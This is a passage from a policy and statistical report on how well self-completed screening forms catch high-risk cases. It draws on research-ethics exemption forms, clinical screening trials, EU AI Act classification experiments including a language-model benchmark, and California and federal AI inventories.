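A partnership of federal agencies and research institutions tested such a form between 2014 and 2017. People who worked on the project describe it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. Ten universities volunteered 542 studies. Investigators completed the online form for each study, which took less than 15 minutes on average, and the university's own board reviewed the study separately.

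The form made a full determination for only 264 of the 542 studies. It flagged about 30% of the 542 because they involved children, prisoners, an instructor's own students or some other complication, and another 120 because the answers suggested that the investigator had trouble with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects". The form's determination matched the board's in 81% of the 264 studies, which leaves about 50 disagreements.

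The developers suggest that agreement might have been as high as 94%, excluding at least 10 cases in which a university applied stricter rules than the government's and up to 23 in which investigators had misunderstood the exempt categories. Excluding the cases with stricter rules is fair, since the form followed the federal ones. But misunderstandings are among the main errors that a self-classification form has to handle, so they should count against it, which brings agreement down to about 85%.

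The account does not give the direction of the errors, which matters more than their number, but two details suggest that the form exempted studies that needed review. First, where a university's rules were stricter, the form presumably exempted studies that the board wanted to review. Second, the form lacked adequate questions about sensitive matters, such as crime and drug use, in studies that could identify participants. The developers have since added questions on these matters.

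Nobody can calculate the form's sensitivity without a count of each kind of error. The 81% figure is weak evidence of sensitivity, because a form that exempted every study might have scored nearly as well if most of the 264 studies were truly exempt.

Other evidence is weaker. The University of Wisconsin–Madison introduced a form that let staff certify that a project was quality improvement and needed no ethics review. *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017) reports that submissions to the ethics office fell by 30% in the first year and another 30% in the second. A few people wrongly certified research projects, but another office stopped the projects, and the ethics office used these cases to improve its questions. The article doesn't mention any check on a sample of the other certified projects, so the number of errors could be much higher.

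Universities have adopted self-determination, which lets researchers decide whether their own studies are exempt from ethics review. UCI Office of Research's *The Exempt Self-Determination Process at UCI* (2025) explains that the ethics board at the University of California, Irvine does not review studies that qualify. The practice clearly saves time, but the published evidence does not show how many studies wrongly go unreviewed.

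### Trials of suicide screening

Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, tested suicide screening in eight American emergency departments. The study, ED-SAFE, had three 16-month phases and enrolled 1,376 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The departments first gave their usual care, then screened every patient for suicide risk, and finally added a follow-up programme for those at risk.

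The follow-up included help with a safety plan and up to seven short phone calls to the patient over the next year. Staff also made up to four calls to someone close to the patient, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Preventing Suicide in the Emergency Department*.

With screening alone, staff identified more people at risk, but the share of enrolled patients who attempted suicide within a year hardly changed (23% with usual care and 22% with screening). It was 18% when patients also received the follow-up. Brown University (2017), where Miller worked, reported that screening plus follow-up reduced risk by 20% and total attempts by 30% compared with usual care.

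These results suggest but don't prove that the follow-up caused the reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the 20% reduction runs from a 37% reduction to a 2% increase. Comparing the follow-up phase with screening alone gives an interval from a 35% reduction to an 11% increase. The departments also went through the phases in the same order, so a general improvement in care could explain part of the reduction.

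*Characteristics differentiating near-term multiple, distal multiple, and single suicide attempters* notes that everyone enrolled had already screened positive for recent suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt in the past week. The comparison therefore leaves out at-risk patients whom nobody identified, which makes it hard to judge how much universal screening helped the people it newly found.

### Trials of screening for partner violence

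Two randomised trials tested whether asking women about violence by a partner makes them safer. In *Screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings* (2009), MacMillan, Wathen and colleagues enrolled 6,743 women at 26 emergency departments, family practices and women's clinics in Ontario. Half the women completed a short questionnaire before seeing a clinician, who was told of any positive result and decided how to respond. The others completed it after their appointment.

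The researchers then followed about 700 women who had reported abuse in the past year. After 18 months, 46% of the screened women had suffered further abuse, compared with 53% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.82 (confidence interval 0.32 to 2.12), so screening might have prevented a great deal of abuse or none. The screened women's quality of life improved slightly more, but more than 40% of each group dropped out, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for this. The screened women reported no harm from being asked.

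*Universal screening for intimate partner violence* (Medical Xpress, 2009) reports that MacMillan and colleagues concluded the results did not justify screening every woman without an effective way to reduce the violence, especially given the resources needed. In an accompanying editorial, according to MDedge, Moracco and Cole wrote that the trial should end any illusion that screening plus "passive referrals" to local services was an adequate response.

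In a larger test of passive referral, published in 2012, Klevens and colleagues randomly assigned 2,708 women at ten primary care centres in Cook County, Illinois, to one of three groups. One group answered screening questions on a computer and received a list of local services, another received only the list, and the third received neither. Fierce Healthcare's *Screening for partner violence doesn't improve outcomes* reports that, after a year, the groups did not differ in quality of life, days lost from work or housework, use of partner-violence services or repeated violence.

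This null result is more informative than the Ontario one. The researchers followed up 87% of the women after a year, and the three groups' average physical health scores were within one point of each other, on a scale where people typically differ by about ten. Most of the women were not being abused, so these averages could hide a benefit to those who were, but the women's reports of repeated violence showed no benefit either. A list of telephone numbers was probably too weak a response to change much, however well the computer identified the women who needed help.

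### An early-warning score and a falls score

Hospitals also use scores to decide which ward patients need closer attention. In the EPOCH trial, published in 2018, Parshuram and colleagues randomly assigned 21 hospitals in seven countries to continue usual care or use a paediatric early-warning system. With the system, nurses scored each child's vital signs, and the score came with recommendations on how often to check the child and when to call a doctor. The trial covered 144,539 discharges.

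Hospitals that used the system had 1.93 deaths per 1,000 discharges and the others had 1.56, but after adjustment the odds of death were about the same (odds ratio 1.01, 0.61 to 1.69). There were only around 250 deaths, so the trial could have missed a reduction of a third. Cases in which a child reached intensive care late and already seriously ill were about 23% less common with the system. The recommendations may therefore have brought help sooner without saving a detectable number of lives, perhaps because so few children die on these wards.

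Nurses in many hospitals add up points for each patient's risk of falling and use the total to choose precautions. Researchers have tested these scores by removing them. *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which Jellett and colleagues (2020) removed the scoring from nine hospital units, one after another, over ten months. The rate of falls did not change, and staff saved time. Morris and colleagues (2021) randomised ten hospitals for three months and also found that falls did not increase without the score.

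These trials removed only the scoring. Nurses could still see that a patient was confused or unsteady and take precautions, so the trials don't show that nurses can stop thinking about falls. The score apparently added nothing to what they would have done without it. Some AI forms may be redundant in the same way. If reviewers already look at every hiring tool, for example, a risk score for hiring tools will not change which ones they review.

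### What followed a flag

| Study | What followed a positive screen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ED-SAFE, screening alone | Usual care | No detectable fall in suicide attempts |
| ED-SAFE, screening and follow-up | Safety plan and up to seven calls to the patient | 20% lower risk of an attempt, not quite statistically significant |
| MacMillan and colleagues | Clinician informed and free to decide | No clear effect on violence |
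| Klevens and colleagues | List of local services | No difference in health or repeated violence |
| EPOCH | Recommended checks and calls for help | Fewer late transfers to intensive care; no detectable effect on deaths |
| Jellett and colleagues | Precautions, with or without a score | Falls unchanged without the score |

The two screens that showed some benefit, in ED-SAFE's final phase and in EPOCH, both came with instructions for what staff should do next. Studies found no clear improvement when clinicians received only the information or patients received only a list. The studies covered different problems and patients, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

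In terms of the four-factor product, universal suicide screening raised the number of people identified, but the usual care that followed was too weak for this to matter much. An AI form could fail in the same way if it sends its flags to a committee with no set task. A company could easily adapt ED-SAFE's three phases to test this. It could give some departments the form alone, give others the form plus a fixed response, such as a meeting with a named reviewer within two weeks, and leave the rest as they are. It could then count how many high-risk systems each group changed before launch. Such changes should be far more common than serious incidents, so even a medium-sized company might learn something within a year.

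## Experiments in which people classify AI systems

Direct evidence on AI triage forms comes from a few experiments in which people classify AI systems under the European Union's AI Act. These experiments can show how often people classify the researchers' cases correctly and which questions confuse them, but not how a system's owner would answer when a launch depends on the answer, or whether a correct answer would prevent harm.

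### The EU test, question by question

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) turned the final text of the Act into an online questionnaire, which two legal experts checked. The table applies the high-risk part of the questionnaire, in order, to an invented tool that scores and ranks job applicants' CVs for a recruiter in Madrid.

| Step | Question | Answer for the CV tool |
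|---|---|---|
| Scope (Articles 2 and 3) | Is it an AI system with a link to the EU, and outside exclusions such as military use? | Yes |
| Prohibited practice (Article 5) | Does it do anything the Act bans, such as social scoring? | No |
| Product safety (Article 6(1), Annex I) | Is it a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment under certain EU product laws? | No |
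| Listed use (Article 6(2), Annex III) | Is its purpose on the list of sensitive uses? | Yes, recruitment |
| Exemption (Article 6(3)) | Does it meet one of the four conditions for posing no significant risk? | The provider might say that it only prepares for the recruiter's decision |
| Profiling (Article 6(3)) | Does it profile people? | Yes, so no exemption applies and the tool is high-risk |

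A system can qualify as high-risk either through the product-safety route or as a listed use. The CV tool's classification depends on the last two rows. A provider who stopped at the exemption could argue that the ranking only helps the recruiter prepare, and conclude that the tool isn't high-risk. The profiling question rules out this argument, because a ranking based on people's work histories evaluates them as individuals. If a form left out that question, or the provider didn't know the legal meaning of "profiling", the screening could miss a tool that strongly influences who gets an interview.

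Small changes to the tool can change its classification. Software that only converts CVs to a common layout would probably qualify as a narrow procedural task. Software that highlights applicants with five years' experience is harder to classify, because it applies a simple rule but still steers the recruiter towards some applicants. If the ranking tool also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, it might be illegal, since the Act bans most emotion recognition at work.

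The postponement described earlier means that the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so these duties were not in force when participants in the experiments below classified systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the postponement did not cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

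The experiments with people also predate the Commission's 2026 guidelines on classification, which contain the six-step checklist described earlier, so they don't show whether the guidelines help. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which will ultimately decide what phrases such as "preparatory task" mean.

### Sixteen people and a decision tree

The best accuracy figures come from a small experiment at Delft University of Technology. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven with a legal background and nine without. Participants sorted one-sentence descriptions of AI systems into four classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. (Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to be open about being AI.)

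Each participant classified four systems using only the text of the Act, then another four using a decision tree, a questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question. The tree had 20 questions, but nobody had to answer more than 12 for any one system. The researchers rotated the cases, so eight people classified each system without the tree and the other eight with it.

Four of the eight systems were "obvious" cases that the draft Act covered, such as a spam filter. Hanif and colleagues scored accuracy only on these four because the others had no agreed answer. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

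| Participants | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal background | 10 of 14 (71%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| No legal background | 11 of 18 (61%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| All | 21 of 32 (66%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |

Each group got only one more answer right with the tree, which could easily be chance. Even if all 32 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy with the tree would run from about 55% to 84%. Everyone also used the tree second, after practising on four other systems. The more useful finding is that people who work with AI, some of them lawyers, got more than a quarter of the easy cases wrong with or without the tree.

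### One high-risk system, eight answers

These accuracy figures combine all four classes, so they do not measure sensitivity to high-risk systems. *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif, 2023), a thesis on the same experiment, reports the results by class. Only one of the obvious systems, which recognises patients' emotions, was high-risk. Four of eight people classified it correctly without the tree, and three of eight did so with the tree.

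In triage, "unacceptable" would also count as a catch, since somebody would then look at the system. Hanif's other figures imply that at most two of the five people who got it wrong with the tree answered "unacceptable". At least three called the system limited-risk and would have let it pass. So between three and five of the eight people using the tree would have caught it.

Eight answers about one system are far too few to estimate the tree's sensitivity. The reference answer is also open to question. Hanif and colleagues list emotion recognition among the changes to the high-risk list between the draft and the adopted Act, so the "obvious" answer may have been less obvious at the time.

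The misses came from the tree's first question, "Does it potentially cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values?" A "no" could take the user straight to a question about whether the system interacts with people, skipping the list of sensitive uses. Nearly half of the participants thought that a system designed to help patients would not cause such harm, and so put it in the limited-risk class.

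People using the tree therefore had to judge the system's harm before they answered factual questions about it. An intake form can avoid this by starting with questions that need less judgement, such as whether the system deals with patients, pupils or job applicants. An owner who believes in a product will often think it harmless, but will find it harder to deny a fact such as its use in hiring.

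### Less agreement on the difficult cases

For the four systems without an agreed answer, Hanif and colleagues could only measure how much participants agreed with each other. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the usual convention, a value below 0.67 is too low to support even tentative conclusions.

| Cases | Without the tree | With the tree |
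|---|---:|---:|
| Obvious | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Difficult | 0.23 | 0.09 |

With the tree, agreement on the difficult cases was barely better than chance. One such case was a system that measures a truck driver's tiredness and plays a sound to keep the driver going longer. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and belonged in the prohibited class. Others thought it benefited drivers and employers, and called it high-risk. This dispute would hardly matter for triage, because either answer leads to scrutiny.

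Other disagreements would matter more. Most people who considered a social robot for children with autism saw a significant potential harm, but some did not and called it limited-risk. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited. If a company had such a person fill in its form, the form would have high sensitivity but create a very long queue for review.

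Hanif and colleagues kept the descriptions short, and several participants asked for details such as the system's purpose, its output and the data it stores. Some of the disagreement probably came from people imagining different systems. Owners know their own systems much better, so they might agree more with an expert who had the same information. But a reviewer who reads only a one-line project summary on an intake form also has to guess at the missing details.

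### Faster for newcomers, slower for experts

The tree's effect on speed depended on whether people already knew the Act.

| Participants | Seconds per case without the tree | Seconds per case with the tree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar with the Act | 74 | 132 |
| Unfamiliar with the Act | 117 | 75 |

All eight people who knew the Act took longer with the tree, although one lawyer who spent 26 minutes on four cases accounts for much of the increase. Seven of the eight who didn't know it were faster. Practice may explain part of their improvement but can't explain why the experts slowed down. Most people who fill in an intake form have probably never read the law behind it, so they resemble the second group. A tree may well save them time, but the experiment gives little reason to think it also makes their answers more accurate.

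Hanif and colleagues tested a decision tree based on a draft of the Act that did not contain the exemptions in Article 6(3). They note that an updated tree would have to include them. The tree originally had questions about the draft's own exceptions, but Hanif removed them because early testers found more than 20 questions discouraging. Participants saw the exceptions only after the tree had given them a result. The experiment therefore does not show how well people apply the exemptions.

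### Practitioners at a large company

Schnitzer and colleagues used the final Act, including its exemptions, and tested their questionnaire on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first phase, 11 employees each classified a real system from their own work while at least two researchers watched. The systems included software that estimates the voltage in a local power grid and video analysis meant to detect fights on trains. In the second phase, the other 67 employees used an improved version of the questionnaire on their own, and the software recorded their clicks.

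The observed sessions show most clearly how people go wrong. Some users could not tell whether their product was an "AI system". Many struggled with "safety component", which the AI Act defines differently from the EU's machinery law. An engineer who knows the machinery definition may apply it here and misclassify the system without noticing.

The product-safety question was even harder because users had to know whether any of 20 EU laws covered their system and whether that law required a third-party assessment. Schnitzer and colleagues concluded that this goes far beyond what most practitioners can reasonably be expected to know. Someone who has never heard of the relevant law will probably answer "no", and a high-risk system can then go undetected.

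Several users also made the opposite mistake and classified the system too strictly. When the questionnaire asked about prohibited practices, they considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of its intended purpose. Rewording the question could reduce these false alarms, but that alone won't give project managers a working knowledge of 20 product laws.

People were more confident when their system had a clear purpose and a settled design, and often struggled when it had many functions or was still in development. This is a problem for organisations that screen systems before building them, and another reason to repeat the questionnaire before launch, as Canadian departments do.

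### Confidence is not accuracy

After the observed sessions, Schnitzer and colleagues asked the 11 users about their experience. Ten replied, and half of those who gave an opinion, at most five people, said they felt confident using the tool without help. The researchers had sometimes explained a question when a user asked, which may have made users more confident.

In the second phase, 21 of the 67 users said they found particular questions difficult, and nine of them named the product-safety question. The tool offered definitions, worked examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details. Users opened the definitions and examples most often, while six people (9%) opened the expert's contact details.

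At least 15 people therefore had difficulty with a question and never looked up whom to ask, even though users rated the availability of an expert more highly than any other form of help. The people who didn't look may have solved the problem with the examples or guessed. In the observed sessions, Schnitzer and colleagues found that an uncertain user may carry on with an answer that could be wrong. An organisation that offers optional advice should not assume that the people who need it will ask for it.

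None of these figures measures accuracy. The researchers mention several misclassifications in the observed sessions but do not count them, and they did not have independent experts classify the 67 systems in the second phase. Someone who misreads "safety component" without noticing will report no difficulty and feel quite confident. Confidence could even rise as accuracy falls if a friendly interface reassures people who should be in doubt.

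Schnitzer and colleagues also conclude that their definitions and examples help people classify systems more consistently. This is plausible, but every user in the second phase had the same help, so there was no comparison group without it. The participants volunteered through internal channels and were probably more interested in the Act than their colleagues. Employees who fill in the form because a purchasing system requires it may take less care.

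### When experts can't decide

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) describes an attempt to classify AI systems before the Act was final. Staff at appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, applied the draft rules to 106 examples from a public library of business uses, such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. Lawyers and experts from the EU institutions helped to check the study.

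| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

Between 18% and 58% of the systems could have been high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases turned out. The Commission had expected 5–15%. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were clearly high-risk and one was unclear, while in accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear.

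Much of the uncertainty came from undefined words. The draft treated software that allocates tasks to workers as high-risk but did not define "task". appliedAI asked whether a route suggestion for a truck driver would count, and thought it might depend on whether the driver could ignore the suggestion without penalty. In that case, the classification would depend on the employer's instructions to its drivers, which the software's developer may never have seen.

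These percentages predate the final Act and do not describe the current law. Some descriptions had too little detail to classify, and appliedAI acknowledged that more detail might have reduced the unclear share. The library was also not a representative sample of European business. The institutions' officials thought that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower-risk class. The final Act settled some of the wording, for example by defining "safety component", although users in Schnitzer and colleagues' study still found that term difficult.

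The exercise is still a useful warning about reference standards. Suppose a form flagged 17 of appliedAI's 19 clear high-risk systems and none of the unclear ones. Its sensitivity would be 89% if every unclear system were really low-risk, but 28% if every one were high-risk. Leaving the unclear cases out, as Hanif and colleagues had to do for accuracy, gives the higher figure and removes the cases on which people most need help. Researchers who report sensitivity should therefore also report how many cases their experts could not settle, and how the result changes with different assumptions about them.

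### Language models as classifiers

A language model could read an owner's description and suggest a class within seconds. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested this on 339 invented systems. They turned the Act's rules into flowcharts and used these to write instructions for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It then generated descriptions for each of four risk classes. A smaller model, mistral-small3.2, read each description with relevant articles of the Act and chose a class.

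| True class | Number of systems | Share the model recognised | Share of its labels that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The model labelled about 76 of the 86 high-risk systems correctly. This result can't be compared with the three out of eight in the Delft experiment because the two sets of cases are too different. The model was much less accurate on harmless systems and gave most of them a stricter label, usually limited-risk. A company that used it would probably add unnecessary transparency notices to many products, but would not have to give all of those products a full review.

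The 88% is a share of systems that another model, gpt-oss-120b, had invented to fit the high-risk class. The researchers treated the class they had requested as each system's true class. No panel of lawyers had classified the descriptions independently, and Davvetas and colleagues say that validation by legal experts is still necessary. Their own checks found doubtful cases, including a "high-risk" system that manipulated social media content to influence voters, which might well be prohibited.

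Many of the descriptions also make the answer obvious. One of the prohibited systems is a "subconscious influence engine" that uses hidden audio to nudge shoppers towards expensive products without their awareness. A real company would be more likely to call this "personalised in-store sound", and might not mention that shoppers can't consciously hear it. The test shows that a model can match an explicit description to the Act, but not that it can recognise a high-risk system from a vague or flattering description.

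A quarter of the invented systems were high-risk, which is probably more than in most organisations. The results imply that the model wrongly labelled nearly 7% of the other systems high-risk. At the same error rates, in an organisation where one system in ten was high-risk, about 60% of its high-risk labels would be correct instead of 82%. That would still be good enough for a reviewer to decide which owners to call first.

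Davvetas and colleagues presented the test mainly as a demonstration of their dataset and kept the setup simple. They used a small model, mistral-small3.2, and the strongest current models would very likely do better. A stronger model could also generate follow-up questions for the owner. But its classification would still depend on what the owner chose to reveal, so its errors would not be independent of the owner's. Giving the same model the design documents as well as the form would be a better second check.

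Other tests cover knowledge of the law. One question in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) is whether every system in Annex III is automatically high-risk. The correct answer is no, because there are exemptions. A model can answer this correctly and still misjudge whether a particular CV tool qualifies for one.

The more important skill is recognising a high-risk system even when its owner plays down the risk, and researchers could test this cheaply. They could take 50 real systems that experts have already classified as high-risk and ask the owners to describe each one twice, once neutrally and once as if trying to avoid a review. If a model flagged 45 of the neutral descriptions but only 30 of the evasive ones, the difference would show how many high-risk systems an organisation could miss by relying on owners' wording.

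### The missing study

None of these studies reports how many high-risk systems a short form catches when the systems' actual owners fill it in. Hanif and colleagues had reference answers but used one-line cases, only one of which was both obvious and high-risk. Schnitzer and colleagues had real systems and real users but no reference answers. Davvetas and colleagues had enough high-risk cases, but these were fictional and generated by a language model. The Delft participants also had nothing to gain from a low rating, whereas providers have an incentive to seek one, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*.

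A blinded study of real systems would fill the gap. Owners would complete the form as part of their normal work. An independent panel like the one described earlier would then classify every system and record doubtful cases separately. Comparing the results would measure the form's sensitivity and show which questions caused the misses.

Such a study would need about 60 high-risk systems to estimate a sensitivity of around 80% to within ten percentage points either way. To find that many, the panel would have to classify about 340 systems if 18% were high-risk, as in appliedAI's sample, or more than 600 if only 10% were. If experts had classified the 67 systems from Schnitzer and colleagues' second phase, they might have found only about a dozen high-risk ones. If users had flagged 10 of 12, the confidence interval for sensitivity would have run from about 55% to 95%.

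Researchers could reduce the work by concentrating on departments where high-risk systems are common, such as human resources, but the results would mostly apply to hiring tools. Several companies could instead pool their systems and share one panel. Companies that sell listed systems in the EU need to classify them before December 2027 anyway, so the main extra work would be the panel's.

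## What public inventories reveal about missed systems

Until somebody runs such a study, public inventories offer the closest look at how organisations screen their own systems. California and the US federal government both require agencies to report which of their systems are high-risk. Journalists and researchers can then check these reports for clearly high-risk systems they already know about. If one is absent, the screen missed it. This method finds only the misses that outsiders know about, so it can't give the total, and it rarely shows whether a miss led to harm.

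### California's first survey

A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. The law defines an automated decision system as one that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. A system is high-risk if the decisions it is used for have "a legal or similarly significant effect", for example on access to housing, education, employment, credit or health care, or in criminal justice.

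Because a system need only assist the decision, a risk score counts even if a parole agent looks at it and then decides personally.

For California's first inventory, officials emailed 204 state bodies, defined "high-risk" on the form and sent weekly reminders. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) states that 198 bodies replied (197 in another passage) and that none reported a high-risk system.

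The news site CalMatters knew of two systems that made this hard to believe. The state's prisons used COMPAS, a tool that scores prisoners' risks and needs. The Employment Development Department had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters when it paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 Christmas holidays. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

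Both departments received the definition and reported in the survey that they had no high-risk systems. The employment department's answer may have been correct, because the survey covered only systems used within the past year. The department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the algorithm, saying the information could help criminals.

Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law themselves. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said. Even when an agency has a contract for a tool, the department doesn't know whether or how the agency uses it.

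### What the second survey found

The second inventory, published in June 2026, covered 182 agencies. That was fewer than in the first, almost entirely because the California State University now counted as one agency instead of 24. Seven agencies received exceptions, mostly because another body had answered for them, and the other 175 replied. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* lists eight systems: six in use, one in development and one discontinued. The table's last column is an estimate based on the published descriptions and news reports.

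| System | Agency | What it does | In use by August 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs to guide their rehabilitation | Yes |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts a felony arrest within three years of release | Very likely |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends penalties for parole violations and whether to end parole | Probably |
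| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment | Sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk | Probably |
| Proctorio | State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | Unknown |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | Unknown |
| Cannabis packaging analyser (in development) | Cannabis Control | Checks whether packaging might appeal to children | Unlikely |
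| Custom GPT for job applications (discontinued) | State University | Identifies applicants who meet the minimum qualifications | Unlikely |

Some of these tools have serious consequences. Prisoners with the highest score on the Static Risk Assessment can't join the state's community re-entry programmes, and parole agents supervise them as "High Control" cases after release.

The first survey's sensitivity depends only on the high-risk systems in use at the time. COMPAS was one of them, because the prisons have used it for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*. If all six systems now in use were already running, the survey missed all six. Agencies reported no systems, so its sensitivity was 0% however many others were in use besides COMPAS.

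This result is exact for that survey but a poor guide to what other surveys would find. Six misses out of six are consistent with a form that normally catches up to 39% of high-risk systems. The misses were also not independent, because three of the systems belong to the corrections department, where one misreading of the law could have excluded all three.

### Why the second survey found more

The legal definition had not changed between the surveys. KPBS reports that the technology department attributed the increase to a more thorough evaluation of agencies' answers, including meetings with agencies. But officials interviewed only the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Those interviews may have uncovered more systems at the same agencies, but they can't explain why ten agencies reported one when none had the year before.

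The news coverage may have embarrassed departments into looking again. Clearer instructions could also have helped, since officials sent detailed guidance and answered questions while agencies completed the survey. Agencies were also allowed to submit a late answer if they found a system after the deadline. The published record doesn't show which of these made a difference, so another government can't tell which to copy.

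Six of the ten agencies that reported systems later withdrew all their entries, seven systems in total. The technology department agreed with each withdrawal, and most look reasonable. For example, the Department of Finance had reported a tool that analyses bills before the legislature, and a science museum had reported a camera system whose automated features were switched off. If the eight listed systems were all among the original entries, the survey's positive predictive value was 8 of 15, or 53%.

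The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of a system called "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge. The department said the system only compiled data and did not materially affect anyone. The law does exclude compilations of data, but the system's name suggests it did more than that, and the published explanation is too short to show whether it did.

The agencies' reasons also show how an agency can narrow a test when applying it. The California Department of Transportation wrote that one of its traffic research tools did not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions. The word "substantially" is not in the statute. The added word made no difference here, because the tool informed broad research rather than decisions about individuals, but an agency could use the same word to exclude a risk score that staff treat as one factor among several.

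The other 165 agencies reported no high-risk systems, and the inventory describes no interviews with them. The follow-up could therefore remove false alarms but had little chance of finding misses, the pattern that causes verification bias. If officials had also interviewed 40 of the 165, chosen at random, and found no unreported systems, then by the rule of three up to about 7.5% of the 165, or 12 agencies, could still have had one. That result would leave plenty of doubt but would be much better than no check.

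The law introduces its six named areas with the word "including", so the list is not complete, and the inventory itself contains tools for unemployment benefits and cannabis packaging. However, a remark in the inventory says that the six areas do not include others that high-risk systems might affect, such as tax. A tax agency that took this remark literally could leave out a tool that selects people for audits.

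KPBS also reported that the inventory omits several of the state's generative AI projects, including a general assistant called Poppy and the State University's version of ChatGPT. These omissions are weaker evidence of missed high-risk systems than that of COMPAS, because an assistant that drafts documents would not normally count as high-risk. It could count if an employee used it to recommend which students to discipline.

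### The federal test

Federal agencies apply a narrower test to far more uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) counts a use as high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action. That decision or action must also have a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on at least one of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to programmes such as education, housing, insurance, credit and employment
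- access to critical government services or resources
- people's health and safety
- public safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, such as valuable property and classified information

OMB presumes that 15 categories of AI use are high-impact, but this presumption also applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of those categories. An official who has already decided that the AI is not a principal basis could conclude that the presumption doesn't apply, and so never write the explanation it requires.

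OMB recognises in the same memorandum that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision. The federal test therefore leaves out some uses that OMB considers risky. An agency that correctly applies the test to such a use has not missed a high-impact system, but the people affected don't get the extra safeguards.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's data file in August 2026, shows that agencies reported 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, designated 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact, and marked another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. According to the register, a simple search of the file for "high-impact" would wrongly add the 110 to the 445. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the same total and the same number of high-impact uses. The inventory counts uses rather than systems,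 so a tool with two uses can appear twice.

Misses would be hardest to find among the remaining 3,056 entries. If 1% of them were truly high-impact, agencies would have missed about 31 uses, and if 5% were, about 153. Even if all 445 designations and all 110 exclusions were right, sensitivity would be 94% in the first case and 74% in the second, and the inventory doesn't contain enough information to tell which is closer.

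The count of 445 is also incomplete because the inventory leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, and agencies may omit most basic and applied research. Some agencies, including the Department of Commerce and the General Services Administration, did not sort uses by risk in their inventories, so a missing label there does not mean the agency judged the use safe.

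### Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services

Departments differ enormously in how often they use the label.

| Department or agency | High-impact uses | All reported uses | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

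NASA has a plausible explanation. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that most of the agency's AI was still in research because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

The difference between Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services (HHS) is more puzzling because both deal with health, though their missions differ. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and its AI helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. HHS does more research, regulation and funding. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), health and medical services are the purpose of 45% of the AI uses at Veterans Affairs but only 20% at HHS.

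But 20% of the HHS inventory is still 89 uses. If HHS had labelled those at the overall Veterans Affairs rate, about 52 would be high-impact, even if all its other uses were harmless. That is probably too high, since software that tracks an outbreak affects patients less directly than software that reads a scan. A more cautious comparison leaves out both departments. The rest of the government labelled about 8% of its uses high-impact, and at that rate HHS would have about 36 across its whole inventory. Different missions probably explain much of the gap with Veterans Affairs, but a count as low as two is still hard to believe.

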